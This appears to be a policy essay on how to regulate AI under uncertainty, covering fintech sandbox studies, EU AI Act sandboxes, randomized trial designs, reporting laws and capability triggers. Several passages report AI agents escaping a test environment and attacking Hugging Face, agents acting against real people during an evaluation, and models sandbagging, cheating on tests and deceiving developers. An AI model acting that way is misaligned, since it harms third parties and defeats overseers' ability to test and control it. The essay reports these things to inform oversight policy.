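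Testing products in a sandbox can show whether a rule is clear. If five of six firms cannot work out what a duty of "human oversight" requires, the duty probably needs redrafting. But a sandbox cannot show whether human oversight protects anyone, because it has no comparison group of similar firms without the duty.

### What the British sandbox did for firms

The best measurements of a sandbox concern the money its firms raised. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) uses the FCA's practice of admitting firms in rounds to compare firms that had already entered with firms that would enter later, a staggered form of difference-in-differences. The data cover 56 firms from 2014 to mid-2019. After entry, the capital a firm raised rose by about 15 per cent, or $700,000 on an average deal. Its chance of raising money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage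 points, compared with an average of 6.1 per cent. The gain faded after about two years. Firms about to enter had not been raising more than the others.

The 15 per cent figure is the less reliable of the two. Firms raised nothing in about 94 per cent of quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so Cornelli and colleagues added one to every amount before taking logarithms. The result depends partly on whether the money is counted in dollars or thousands of dollars, but they found similar effects with statistical models designed for data with many zeros.

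Cornelli and colleagues also matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 similar firms that never entered, and found almost the same rise in funding. About 75 per cent of the sandbox firms were still operating in early 2022, against about 60 per cent of the matched firms. This gap is weaker evidence than the funding result, because researchers can only compare the survival of firms the FCA chose with that of firms outside the sandbox, not a firm's survival before and after entry.

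Comparing the firms admitted to a sandbox with those rejected is open to selection bias, the error that arises when those who receive a treatment already differ from those who do not. Suppose 100 firms apply, of which 50 are strong, with an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and 50 are weak, with a 40 per cent chance. The regulator admits 40 strong firms and 10 weak ones, and the sandbox has no effect on survival. On average, 72 per cent of the admitted firms will survive, against 48 per cent of the rejected ones, so the sandbox will look very successful.

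Matching firms by age, industry and location reduces this bias, but it cannot account for qualities that only the FCA saw in the applications. Raw success rates are even weaker evidence of the sandbox's effect. CMS Law-Now, a legal news service, reported the FCA's finding that 90 per cent of firms that completed a test in the first round were moving towards a wider launch. Nobody can tell how much the sandbox contributed to this without knowing how many firms would have launched anyway.

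Hellmann and colleagues tried to separate the FCA's choice of firms from the sandbox's effect on them. They paired 38 sandbox firms with 38 others of the same age and industry. The sandbox firms raised money in 17.4 per cent of quarters and the others in 12.8 per cent. But the sandbox firms had raised money slightly more often before they entered (19.6 per cent of quarters) than afterwards (16.2 per cent). Using company accounts, they also found that sandbox firms were larger than the firms they were paired with but did not grow significantly after entry. They concluded that the sandbox mattered more for picking good companies than for improving them.

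The two studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Hellmann and colleagues estimate that entering a sandbox lowered a firm's chance of raising money in a given quarter by 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. That range includes the 3.1-point rise that Cornelli and colleagues found. Hellmann and colleagues studied so few firms that they could easily have missed a real gain.

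The FCA could have measured the effect of admission to its sandbox by choosing firms at random from the applicants that met its criteria. Publishing the names of rejected firms would also have helped, because researchers could then have compared firms that were narrowly admitted with those that were narrowly rejected.

Part of the gain may come from advice rather than testing. Cornelli and colleagues found that the effect was about half as large for firms whose chief executive had a background in law or finance. If advice is what helps, an office that answers firms' questions might provide much of the same benefit at lower cost.

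Neither study measured whether customers were better off or tested a financial rule. Legislators can conclude that an AI sandbox may help small firms attract investors, which is a reasonable aim but different from learning which rules work.

### The EU's AI sandboxes

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, which it may run jointly with other countries. A 2026 amendment postponed the deadline by a year, to 2 August 2027. It also allows the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, to open an EU-wide sandbox for the systems the office supervises. These include most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Firms join voluntarily and agree with the authority on a plan that may include supervised tests in real-world conditions.

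Spain is the furthest ahead in setting up a sandbox. According to Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, the Spanish sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish authority drew on the experience to publish compliance guidelines that December. Marcelin cites an August 2025 count in which five other countries were setting up sandboxes, four had said they would, and 16 had announced no plans.

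The Commission published draft rules for running the sandboxes in December 2025. The draft would require authorities to issue an exit report for each project and publish annual reports on their sandboxes, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. It was still open to changes in March 2026, when the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) commented on it.

A country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day cannot report on the first full year until August 2028, when the Commission's first broad reports on the Act are due. Only countries that open theirs earlier can supply evidence in time to influence those reports.

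Differences between countries may also make the evidence harder to interpret. Marcelin warns that some authorities will have more resources than others, and that firms may seek out the least strict sandbox. If they do, a high pass rate in one country could reflect either careful firms or easy tests.

### How a lesson reaches the law, and where it gets lost

*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi et al., 2026) describes regulatory learning at three levels. Firms find out what a legal duty means in practice, national authorities and standards bodies collect what the firms have learned, and the Commission adapts the rules. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2026) divides this process into five steps: map, assess, report, learn and adapt. The table applies those steps to a start-up whose software ranks job applicants. The Act requires the software to be suitably robust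 but doesn't define robustness numerically.

| Step | What should happen | How the lesson can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Map | The start-up and the authority turn "robust" into a test | Other firms choose different tests, so nobody can compare the results |
| Assess | They run the test | There is no agreed pass mark |
| Report | They describe the test in an exit report | The start-up refuses to share the report |
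| Learn | National authorities look for patterns across many reports | The reports on failed tests are missing |
| Adapt | The Commission revises its guidance or proposes an amendment | Those who can change the law don't act on the lesson |

The most information is probably lost at the reporting step. Under the original text of the Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the Commission may read an exit report only if the firm agrees, and the public may read it only if both the firm and the national authority agree. Firms whose software failed have the least reason to agree, so the reports the Commission sees will probably make the duties look easier to meet than they are. The report also counts in a firm's favour when the firm seeks certification, so the firm has a motive to keep embarrassing findings out of it.

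Sandboxes can operate with less confidentiality. Norway's data protection authority has run one since 2020, taking three or four projects a year, and Ruschemeier reports that it publishes a detailed exit report on each project. Firms still applied despite this publication. The EU could follow Norway by making publication a condition of entry, with trade secrets removed.

The Commission can revise guidance and some detailed rules itself, but only Parliament and the member states can amend the Act. Ruschemeier points out that the authority gains the knowledge from a sandbox, while the legislature has the power to change the law. Spain's guidelines show that lessons from a test can still inform official advice without a vote.

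Buscemi and colleagues cite a 2025 review of ten years of financial sandboxes that found little evidence that benefits to participating firms had improved the wider regulatory system. To do better, they recommend that authorities set their objectives in advance, keep negative results, report in comparable formats and create a way for findings to change guidance or rules. Their five steps do not supply the tests themselves, which they acknowledge are the hard part.

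Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that some legal uncertainty is useful, because firms and authorities have to work out together what a vague duty should mean, and a technical standard adopted too early would end that work. On this view, the EU should run its sandboxes before it finalises its standards. But until then, firms have to design products without knowing what will count as compliance. The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because the standards were missing.

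### Varying the rule itself

Even a complete set of exit reports would describe only firms that were subject to the rule. To measure the rule's effects, lawmakers have to apply it to some firms and not others. Perault and Babwah Brennen, in *Translating Tech Policy Experimentation Into Practice*, call this a policy experiment and propose one for certifying age verification services. They distinguish it from a sandbox, which tests new products by relaxing existing rules rather than testing new rules on existing products.

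Their draft bill for a sandbox on online violence would let platforms try new ways to reduce violent content for 12 months, during which the state would not enforce some privacy, consumer protection and antitrust laws against those trials. A committee would publish yearly findings, and the scheme would expire after four years. That is better reporting than most sandboxes have, but the bill doesn't require a comparison group, so the committee would struggle to tell whether a platform's new tool had reduced violence.

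European governments have some experience with trial rules. *Experimental Regulations for AI* (Ranchordas, 2021) traces experimental laws back to seventeenth-century France. The French constitution has expressly allowed them since 2003, German municipalities have used them in education, and the Netherlands has used them for traffic safety and urban planning. Ranchordas writes that such experiments should in theory cover a representative sample and have clear objectives that regulators can use to evaluate the results. Volunteers in a sandbox are not a representative sample.

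Suppose a government is considering two rules for employers that use hiring software. Rule A requires a yearly bias audit, and rule B requires a person to review every automatic rejection. The government randomly divides employers into four groups. Inspectors send every employer applications from invented candidates who meet all the job requirements, and count how many per 1,000 the employer rejects. All employers must follow both rules from 2029.

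| Rules in 2028 | Rejections per 1,000 in 2027 | Rejections per 1,000 in 2028 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 200 | 190 | −10 |
| A only | 202 | 172 | −30 |
| B only | 199 | 177 | −22 |
| Both | 201 | 141 | −60 |

Rejections fell by 10 even where neither rule applied, perhaps because the software improved. Subtracting that change gives an effect of −20 for rule A, −12 for rule B and −50 for the two together. The separate effects add up to only −32, so the remaining −18 comes from combining the rules. The audits may, for example, help reviewers spot rejections they should distrust.

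If the government had applied both rules to every employer in 2028, it would have seen only an overall fall of about 60. Starting B a year after A would not have shown the effect of B without A either. Drawing lots also largely justifies the parallel-trends assumption, because large groups of employers chosen by chance will be on similar paths.

If the change in rejections varies between employers with a standard deviation of 40 per 1,000, the government needs about 63 employers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting rule A's effect. To have the same chance of detecting the extra effect of combining the rules, it needs about 155 per group, or 620 across the four groups. A trial of that size is feasible for hiring software, which thousands of employers use.

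Legislatures can get much of the same information by varying only the start dates. Parliament passes rules A and B for the whole country, and a lottery decides which regions start with A, which with B, which with both, and which wait a year before starting either. This is easier to administer than assigning rules to individual employers, but a country has far fewer regions than employers, so the estimates are less precise.

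Staggering by firm size is more common, because small firms usually ask for extra time. It gives a poorer comparison, since large firms differ from small ones in many ways besides their start date. The government can avoid this problem by drawing lots for start dates separately among large, medium and small firms.

Each duty in the AI Act begins on the same day in all 27 EU countries, so the Act's own timetable does not provide this kind of evidence. The sandboxes are an exception because countries are opening them at different times. Researchers could compare start-ups in countries that already have a sandbox with start-ups in countries that don't yet, though better-prepared governments will probably open theirs first, which could bias the comparison.

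A staggered trial also has an end date, because no comparison group is left once every employer follows both rules. If that happens after one year, a rule that takes three years to work will look weak. Lawmakers can extend the trial, but then some people go without the rule's protection for longer.

### Unequal treatment, global firms and small numbers

Ranchordas reports that lawyers have often distrusted experimental regulation because it can conflict with equal treatment, legal certainty and the unity of the law. Under such a trial, identical employers face different duties and equally qualified applicants get different protection. In the example, applicants to employers with neither rule face about 50 more wrongful rejections per 1,000 for a year. Legislators should not run the trial if they already know this.

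Defenders of staggered trials reply that legislators usually don't know whether a rule will work, and that a government short of inspectors has to begin somewhere. They add that drawing lots avoids favouritism and that every employer ends up under the same rules. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a related argument in 2008, when it upheld the EU's emissions trading system as a justified first stage. The steelmaker Arcelor had complained that the system covered steel but not competing materials such as aluminium. The defence is weaker when the harm is grave and irreversible, because people harmed during the trial don't benefit from what legislators learn.

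Large technology firms operate everywhere, so changes a hiring platform makes for the regions with rule A may also reach the comparison regions. Regulators can sometimes solve this by assigning different rules to groups of users instead of regions. Online companies routinely show different versions of a product to random groups of users. A law could require a chatbot company to give some adults a break reminder every hour and others every three hours, and to share the results. This works for features that users see, but not for duties that apply to the whole company, such as an audit.

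A company that dislikes rule B could also sabotage the trial by telling its reviewers to approve every rejection without looking, so that the rule appears useless and legislators drop it. Inspectors who send their own test applications can measure the outcome without relying on the company's data, but they can't prevent the sabotage, so they would also have to check how the reviews were done.

The objection that a trial would include too few companies is hardest to answer for frontier AI, which only a handful of companies develop. Suppose the law randomly assigns three of six developers to outside safety testing and lets the other three test their own models. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so if outside testing had no effect, the three companies assigned to it would still all have fewer safety incidents than the other three one time in 20. If even one of them had more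 incidents than a company that tested its own models, the evidence would be much weaker. Dividing six companies among four groups would leave some groups with only one member.

Regulators can get a larger sample by randomizing model releases instead of companies. Each developer releases several models over a few years, and regulators could choose at random which ones outside experts test. But a developer will apply what it learns from one outside test to its next model, so tested and untested releases will become more alike. Disasters would also remain too rare for the trial to measure any effect on them.

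Regulators should randomly assign models only between two kinds of safety check that both seem adequate, because leaving a dangerous model unchecked would be indefensible. For example, they could send half the models to one outside laboratory and half to two laboratories working separately, then count the serious flaws found before release. They would learn whether a second laboratory is worth the cost, but not how much safer outside testing makes the models.

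## The case for acting before the evidence is in

Staggered trials take years, and lawmakers can justify them only if the harm in the meantime is tolerable. Some researchers think that, for the most advanced AI models, there isn't enough time for such trials and the harm would be too great. Casper and colleagues go further and treat a poor understanding of AI's risks as a reason to regulate.

Casper and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as food law does when it bans certain ingredients. Process rules govern how developers do it, as food law does when it requires nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it makes process rules more urgent, because those rules produce the evidence that lawmakers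 lack.

### Who produces the evidence

A legislature that waits for evidence depends on what researchers study and what companies publish. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the behaviour but never published a report on the choices that led to it, so other developers could learn little from the episode.

Companies sometimes disclose bad news. In July 2026, AI agents inside OpenAI got out of a supposedly secure environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI published an account of it. A month later, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, were still reporting new details about how the agents had worked together. They also covered the White House's decision to keep its framework for evaluating frontier models private, so governments withhold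 information too.

Researchers also study what they can easily measure. Testers can quickly check whether a chatbot insults a particular group, and developers can train it to stop. Subtler bias, in the words a chatbot associates with different people, often survives that training and is harder to detect. A legislature that acted only on measured harms would address the insults and overlook the subtler bias. Similarly, nobody measured NetzDG's effect on lawful speech.

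Money is another influence on AI research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues also cite a finding that a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point worked for big technology companies or taken their money.

Company funding does not make a result wrong, and the skew in the evidence does not always favour the companies. For example, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the company's highest danger level for hacking. The strongest part of the argument is that outsiders mostly see what companies choose to test and publish. A duty to disclose might correct that, but waiting longer will not.

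### Tobacco, ozone and saccharin

Casper and colleagues also argue from history. In debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, industries facing regulation funded research that cast doubt on the danger and said it was too early to act. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. The paper prints both passages, unlabelled, beside one from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047, and readers will struggle to tell them apart.

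People can call for more evidence in good faith, so a resemblance to the tobacco industry's arguments proves little. It matters more whether the evidence already existed. The US Surgeon General had concluded in January 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so by 1965 the tobacco industry was disputing evidence that already existed.

The evidence on AI is more mixed than the evidence on tobacco. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence as robust for some harms, such as those from AI-made media, but as consisting of modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks from future, more capable systems. Tobacco is therefore a fair comparison when a company denies the harm done by fake intimate images, but a poor one when people disagree about whether a future model could escape human control.

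Ozone is closer to that second case. In 1974 chemists predicted that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. If legislators had insisted on measured damage, the ban would have come years later.

The danger turned out to be real in all these examples, so they cannot show how often early warnings are wrong. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban saccharin because rats fed large doses had developed bladder cancer. Congress blocked the ban, ordered more research and required a warning label in the meantime. Scientists later concluded that the process causing cancer in rats did not apply to people, and in 2000 the government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens. An immediate ban would have deprived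 Americans, including people with diabetes, of the only artificial sweetener then on sale.

The saccharin case partly supports the distinction between process rules and substantive ones, since Congress imposed the label at once and postponed the ban. But the label stayed for 23 years, so even a light rule can outlast the reason for it. California's furniture standard, a substantive rule, did more harm. The serious mistake in both cases, made in California and narrowly avoided with saccharin, was a rule about the product itself.

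### How fast the models change

The strongest practical argument against waiting is that AI is advancing quickly. The clearest measurements of its pace come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into and take over without human help.

One cyber range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's model became the first to finish the range, and that it averaged 22 steps over its ten attempts.

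AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has much stronger defences, and its designers planted no weak point for a model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had solved it.

| Model | Range | Successful runs | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | not given |
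| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

The Zero Energy figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Constantin also reports that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

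For these tests, AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which ordinary users cannot do, and no human defenders were trying to stop the attack. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The tests measure what the models can do, but not how many criminals will use them or how much damage will follow.

AI capabilities are advancing much faster than the evaluations that sequenced regulation relies on. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of the cyber tasks, in hours of an expert's time, that models can complete 80% of the time. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months.

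Even a well-prepared government would need about 38 months to evaluate a new law and amend it. In that time, the tasks AI models can complete would become 27 times longer if their length doubled every eight months, and about 270 times longer if it doubled every 4.7 months. Neither rate can be relied on to last that long. But even if the true rate were much slower than either estimate, legislators would learn little about the models of 2030 from a study of how a 2026 law affected hacking with 2026 models.

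The argument from speed has limits. For some rules, model progress hardly matters. A study of whether people behave differently when a chatbot discloses that it is a machine should still be useful after the next release. Speed also counts against hasty rules. Bengio and colleagues point out that some laws apply only to models trained with computing power above a set threshold, while developers increasingly improve models by letting them use more computing power when they answer. A threshold that was sensible when chosen can miss dangerous models a few years later.

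Lawmakers can learn what a new model can do much sooner than they can learn what a law has changed. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published its results on 1 December, less than three weeks later. The first estimate of NetzDG's effect took almost four years.

### Harms that nobody can undo

Delay is riskier when the harm is permanent. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download and run it. The developer cannot recall the weights, and users can remove the safeguards more easily than if the model ran only on the company's servers. AISI found in 2026 that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro match the hacking ability of closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

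OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If the gap between closed and open models holds, anyone could download a model with the same abilities between March and June 2027. AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps. But the European Commission's first broad reports on the AI Act are not due until August 2028, so even if the gap were much longer, they would come too late to influence the release of such a model.

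The rarest harms also leave nothing to study beforehand. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. An evaluator who counted only disasters would have had no warning.

Yet there was evidence of danger before the Challenger disaster. Engineers had found damaged seals on the boosters after earlier flights, and on the eve of the launch they warned that cold weather would make the seals less reliable. Managers overruled them. The damaged seals were better evidence about the risk than the record of safe launches. Officials who want to prevent a first AI disaster therefore need to hear about similar warning signs, such as an agent that gets out of a test environment and harms nobody.

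Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting early and waiting for conclusive data the "evidence dilemma", a term Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also use. Bengio's group traces the dilemma to gaps in the science, companies' private knowledge of their own models, competition that rewards speed over safety, and governments that take years to pass a major law while the models improve every month. They recommend no policy because governments asked them only to summarise the science, but they report that China, the EU and the United States have begun to require or request more information from developers.

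### Rules that produce evidence

People who call for evidence and people who call for early action agree on more than they appear to. In 2024 seventeen academics published an article urging evidence-based AI policy. Casper and colleagues objected that its goals, such as a taxonomy of risks, were too vague to tell when researchers had met them. They also criticised five of the seventeen for not disclosing ties to companies.

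All seventeen, with three colleagues, later wrote *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. The paper warns that evidence is far from certain to inform policy, and argues that policy should speed up the production of evidence. Two of the three new co-authors, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had helped lead the expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. That group's recommendations shaped SB 53.

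This first step has wide support. In his report for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which is intended to summarise what AI researchers around the world agree on, recommends that policymakers set up reporting by frontier developers.

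Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives for such rules. Fourteen each help answer one of four questions, and the fifteenth is to make the documents available to regulators in full and to the public with sensitive parts removed.

| What officials want to know | Objectives that would help | What would stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who is building advanced models? | Registration; reports on computing power | Models that fall below the threshold |
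| What does the developer fear, and what is it doing about it? | Model descriptions; internal risk assessments; plans to reduce risk; security measures; shutdown procedures | Whether the measures work |
| Is the developer right? | Government testing institutes; independent assessments; courts that compare developers' documents | Abilities that the tests fail to reveal |
| What happens after release? | Monitoring reports; incident reports; protection for whistleblowers; labels on AI-generated content | Harm that nobody notices or traces to AI |

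By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 and partly adopted five, while the United States had adopted only one, a government institute. American states have since added several.

California's SB 53, already in force, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce the risk of catastrophe. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of serious dangers.

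New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Developers of these models must report critical incidents within 72 hours, and those with yearly revenues above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework. A third law, Illinois's SB 315, also begins in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

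Registration will give New York State a list of the companies its law covers, which New York City lacked for its hiring law. The state has also prepared for enforcement earlier than the city did. The registration portal opened on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

Reporting duties reduce the conflict between acting and waiting because they can start before anyone knows which stricter rule should follow. They don't require changes to the product, so a mistaken reporting duty usually does less harm than a mistaken ban. The reports can also provide a baseline for measuring the effects of a later rule. If New York required an emergency shutdown mechanism in 2029, it could compare incidents after the rule with two years of earlier reports.

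Politicians may not wait for those reports, however. California's emergency office will not publish its first summary of incidents until 2027. In September 2026, over three months before New York's RAISE Act was due to start, Governor Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

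### What reports cost and what they miss

Acting early most obviously burdens developers, but Casper and colleagues argue that the burden is light because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to take the most demanding steps, such as risk assessments. They use a similar argument to defend thresholds based on computing power, which Dickinson and Frazier criticise because many more models will soon cross them. A registration rule that covers too many companies creates some unnecessary paperwork, whereas a ban that is too broad could keep harmless products off the market. This defence works better for registration than for independent audits, which smaller developers may find expensive.

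A second objection is that reports will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy. That is mostly right, but it assumes officials judge the evidence without outside pressure. Auditors and compliance firms that make money from a reporting law have an interest in expanding it, whatever the reports contain.

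Mandatory reports also change what people write down. Lawyers often advise companies not to record dangers in emails, because opponents can use the emails in court. In 1981 a California appeal court upheld damages against Ford over the Pinto's fuel tank, in a case where the company's internal documents counted against it. Casper and colleagues see this legal risk as a reason to make documentation compulsory. But compulsory documents can still be uninformative, like many of the platforms' statements of reasons under the DSA.

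Fines under the RAISE Act are unlikely to make a company speak up if it has a strong reason to stay silent. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is under 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to have to register. The EU's Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6 per cent of annual revenue.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. New York's list includes losing control of a model and the theft of its weights, but only if someone dies or is injured. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would not count under either heading, although it is a similar kind of warning to the damaged seals before the Challenger disaster. California's definition does include one kind of near miss, when a model outside a test deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.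 Officials who want early warnings need more categories like that one.

New York exempts incident reports from its public records law, which also limits who can study them. Companies would probably report less frankly if competitors and hackers could read about their weaknesses, so some secrecy is reasonable. But independent researchers produced the only causal estimates of NetzDG's effects, and they could do so because the tweets were public. A state that keeps its incident reports secret will have to analyze them itself or give vetted researchers access.

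Europe's experience also shows that even a large number of reports can be a poor measure of the underlying problem. Complaint counts under NetzDG depended on how each platform designed its form, and counts of AI incidents could depend on how well developers look for them. Suppose developers have 20 serious incidents in 2027 and notice and report 10. The next year a new rule cuts the number of incidents to 15, but better monitoring lets developers notice and report 12. Reports would rise by a fifth while incidents fell by a quarter, and an official who saw only the reports would conclude that the rule had failed.

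Legislators can avoid some of this by fixing the definitions before the first reports arrive and by requiring figures on how much people use each model. They could also let inspectors search a sample of developers' logs for incidents the developers missed. If inspectors found that developers had noticed 50 per cent of incidents one year and 80 per cent the next, they could correct the totals in the example. Bengio and colleagues are uncertain how useful the existing reporting schemes will be, because the schemes are so new.

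Gathering evidence can also be dangerous. AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It has since tightened the security of its tests. A law that requires many companies to test for dangerous abilities would increase these risks unless it also set standards for the testing environment.

### Capability triggers

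Reports arrive only after a rule takes effect, and a legislature that receives alarming ones may still need years to respond. A capability trigger, which imposes a duty only once AI systems reach a stated level of ability, shortens that delay. Legislators debate in advance the duty and the evidence that should activate it, so they do not need a new vote when that evidence arrives.

AI companies have used voluntary versions, called if-then commitments, since 2023. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out new attacks on protected targets given only a broad goal. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary, the response is to halt further development until safeguards and security meet the standard for that level.

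The trigger had some effect in 2026. When OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, it scaled up testing of its safeguards and security controls. In November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical and launched it. AISI's results support the rating, but they came from tests with the safeguards off, so they don't show whether the safeguards were strong enough to justify the launch. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged its own response. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone else to check such a judgement before a release.

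SB 53 goes a little further by letting California fine a large developer that ignores its own published framework. The developer still decides what the framework contains, including where to set the threshold.

A legislature could set the trigger itself. For example, a law could require a developer to have an outside laboratory test a model's safeguards before release if a public testing body finds that the model can take over a hardened test network in at least five of ten runs. Developers would know the condition in advance, and those with weaker models would face no extra duty. AISI's experience suggests several ways this law could fail.

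A model may cross the threshold without warning. A trigger tied to the Zero Energy range would have gone from unmet to fully met in one generation of models, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run that finished. Legislators could use an easier range, such as The Last Ones, as an early warning. But if the rule required success in half of attempts, Claude Mythos Preview's three successes in ten on that range would not have counted.

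The result also depends on how many times testers run the model and how much they spend. If a model's true success rate is 30 per cent, a tester who runs it only three times has a 34 per cent chance of seeing no successes. Spending matters as much, and AISI has shown that raising the limit on computing power changes the ability it measures. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy cost $168 or more. A tester who stopped each run at $100 would have recorded at most six successes in twelve, making a certain result look borderline. The law therefore has to specify the number of runs and the budget, and someone has to update both.

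Models can also distort test results. They increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and some have deliberately underperformed in experiments. Cheating can cause the opposite error by making a model appear to have a skill it lacks, and AISI found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations. Testers' mistakes add to the doubt, and a developer facing months of delay would have good reason to argue in court that the setup error in Zero Energy invalidated the finding.

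Legislators can decide in advance how a rule treats unclear test results. If the duty applies only once testers prove that a model is dangerous, a model with unclear results is exempt. If it applies whenever the developer cannot rule the danger out, which is in effect the standard OpenAI's statement used, some harmless models will face extra testing, but companies will gain nothing by making their results hard to interpret. The second approach suits a moderate duty, such as outside testing, better than a ban.

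A trigger for a stricter duty relies on evidence about the models, which arrives in weeks, so it avoids the long wait for evidence about an earlier law. But that evidence cannot show whether the stricter duty works. To judge that, evaluators would need comparable incident records from before and after the trigger, so reporting rules would have to come first.

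## How to weigh waiting against acting now

Suppose a country has had a chatbot law for a year, and its legislators are deciding whether to enact a stricter one now or wait for an evaluation of the existing law. If the existing law has largely solved the problem, the new one will cost firms money for little benefit. If it hasn't, people will continue to be harmed until the new law takes effect. Economists treat this as a decision under uncertainty. They list what may turn out to be true, give each possibility a probability, and compare the choices by their expected value, which is the average result weighted by those probabilities.

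An evaluation is useful only if it could change what legislators do. The value of information is the expected value of the best choice with the information, minus that of the best choice without it.

Keeping a choice open can also be valuable. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. A planner who replaces every uncertain future value with its average will build such roads too often, even if he doesn't mind risk, because he ignores the chance to learn more before destroying the forest. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, made the same argument about developing natural areas.

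The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a government deciding whether to clear a forest for farming. If the government waits and learns that the forest is valuable, keeping it yields a total of 320. If the forest turns out to be worth little, keeping it yields only 60. Clearing it after waiting yields 140 in both cases, so a government that waits can choose the better result in each. Economists call the gain from waiting the quasi-option value. It depends on uncertainty, an irreversible decision, and a real prospect of learning more. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that it can't exceed the value of the information.

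### When both the harm and the law are hard to reverse

Advocates of sequencing can argue for waiting because laws are hard to undo. But some harms are also hard to undo, which favours acting early. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes both effects. One reason to wait is that a power company can't recover the money it spent on equipment to clean its smoke if the pollution proves harmless. But greenhouse gases stay in the air for many years, which is a reason to act early.

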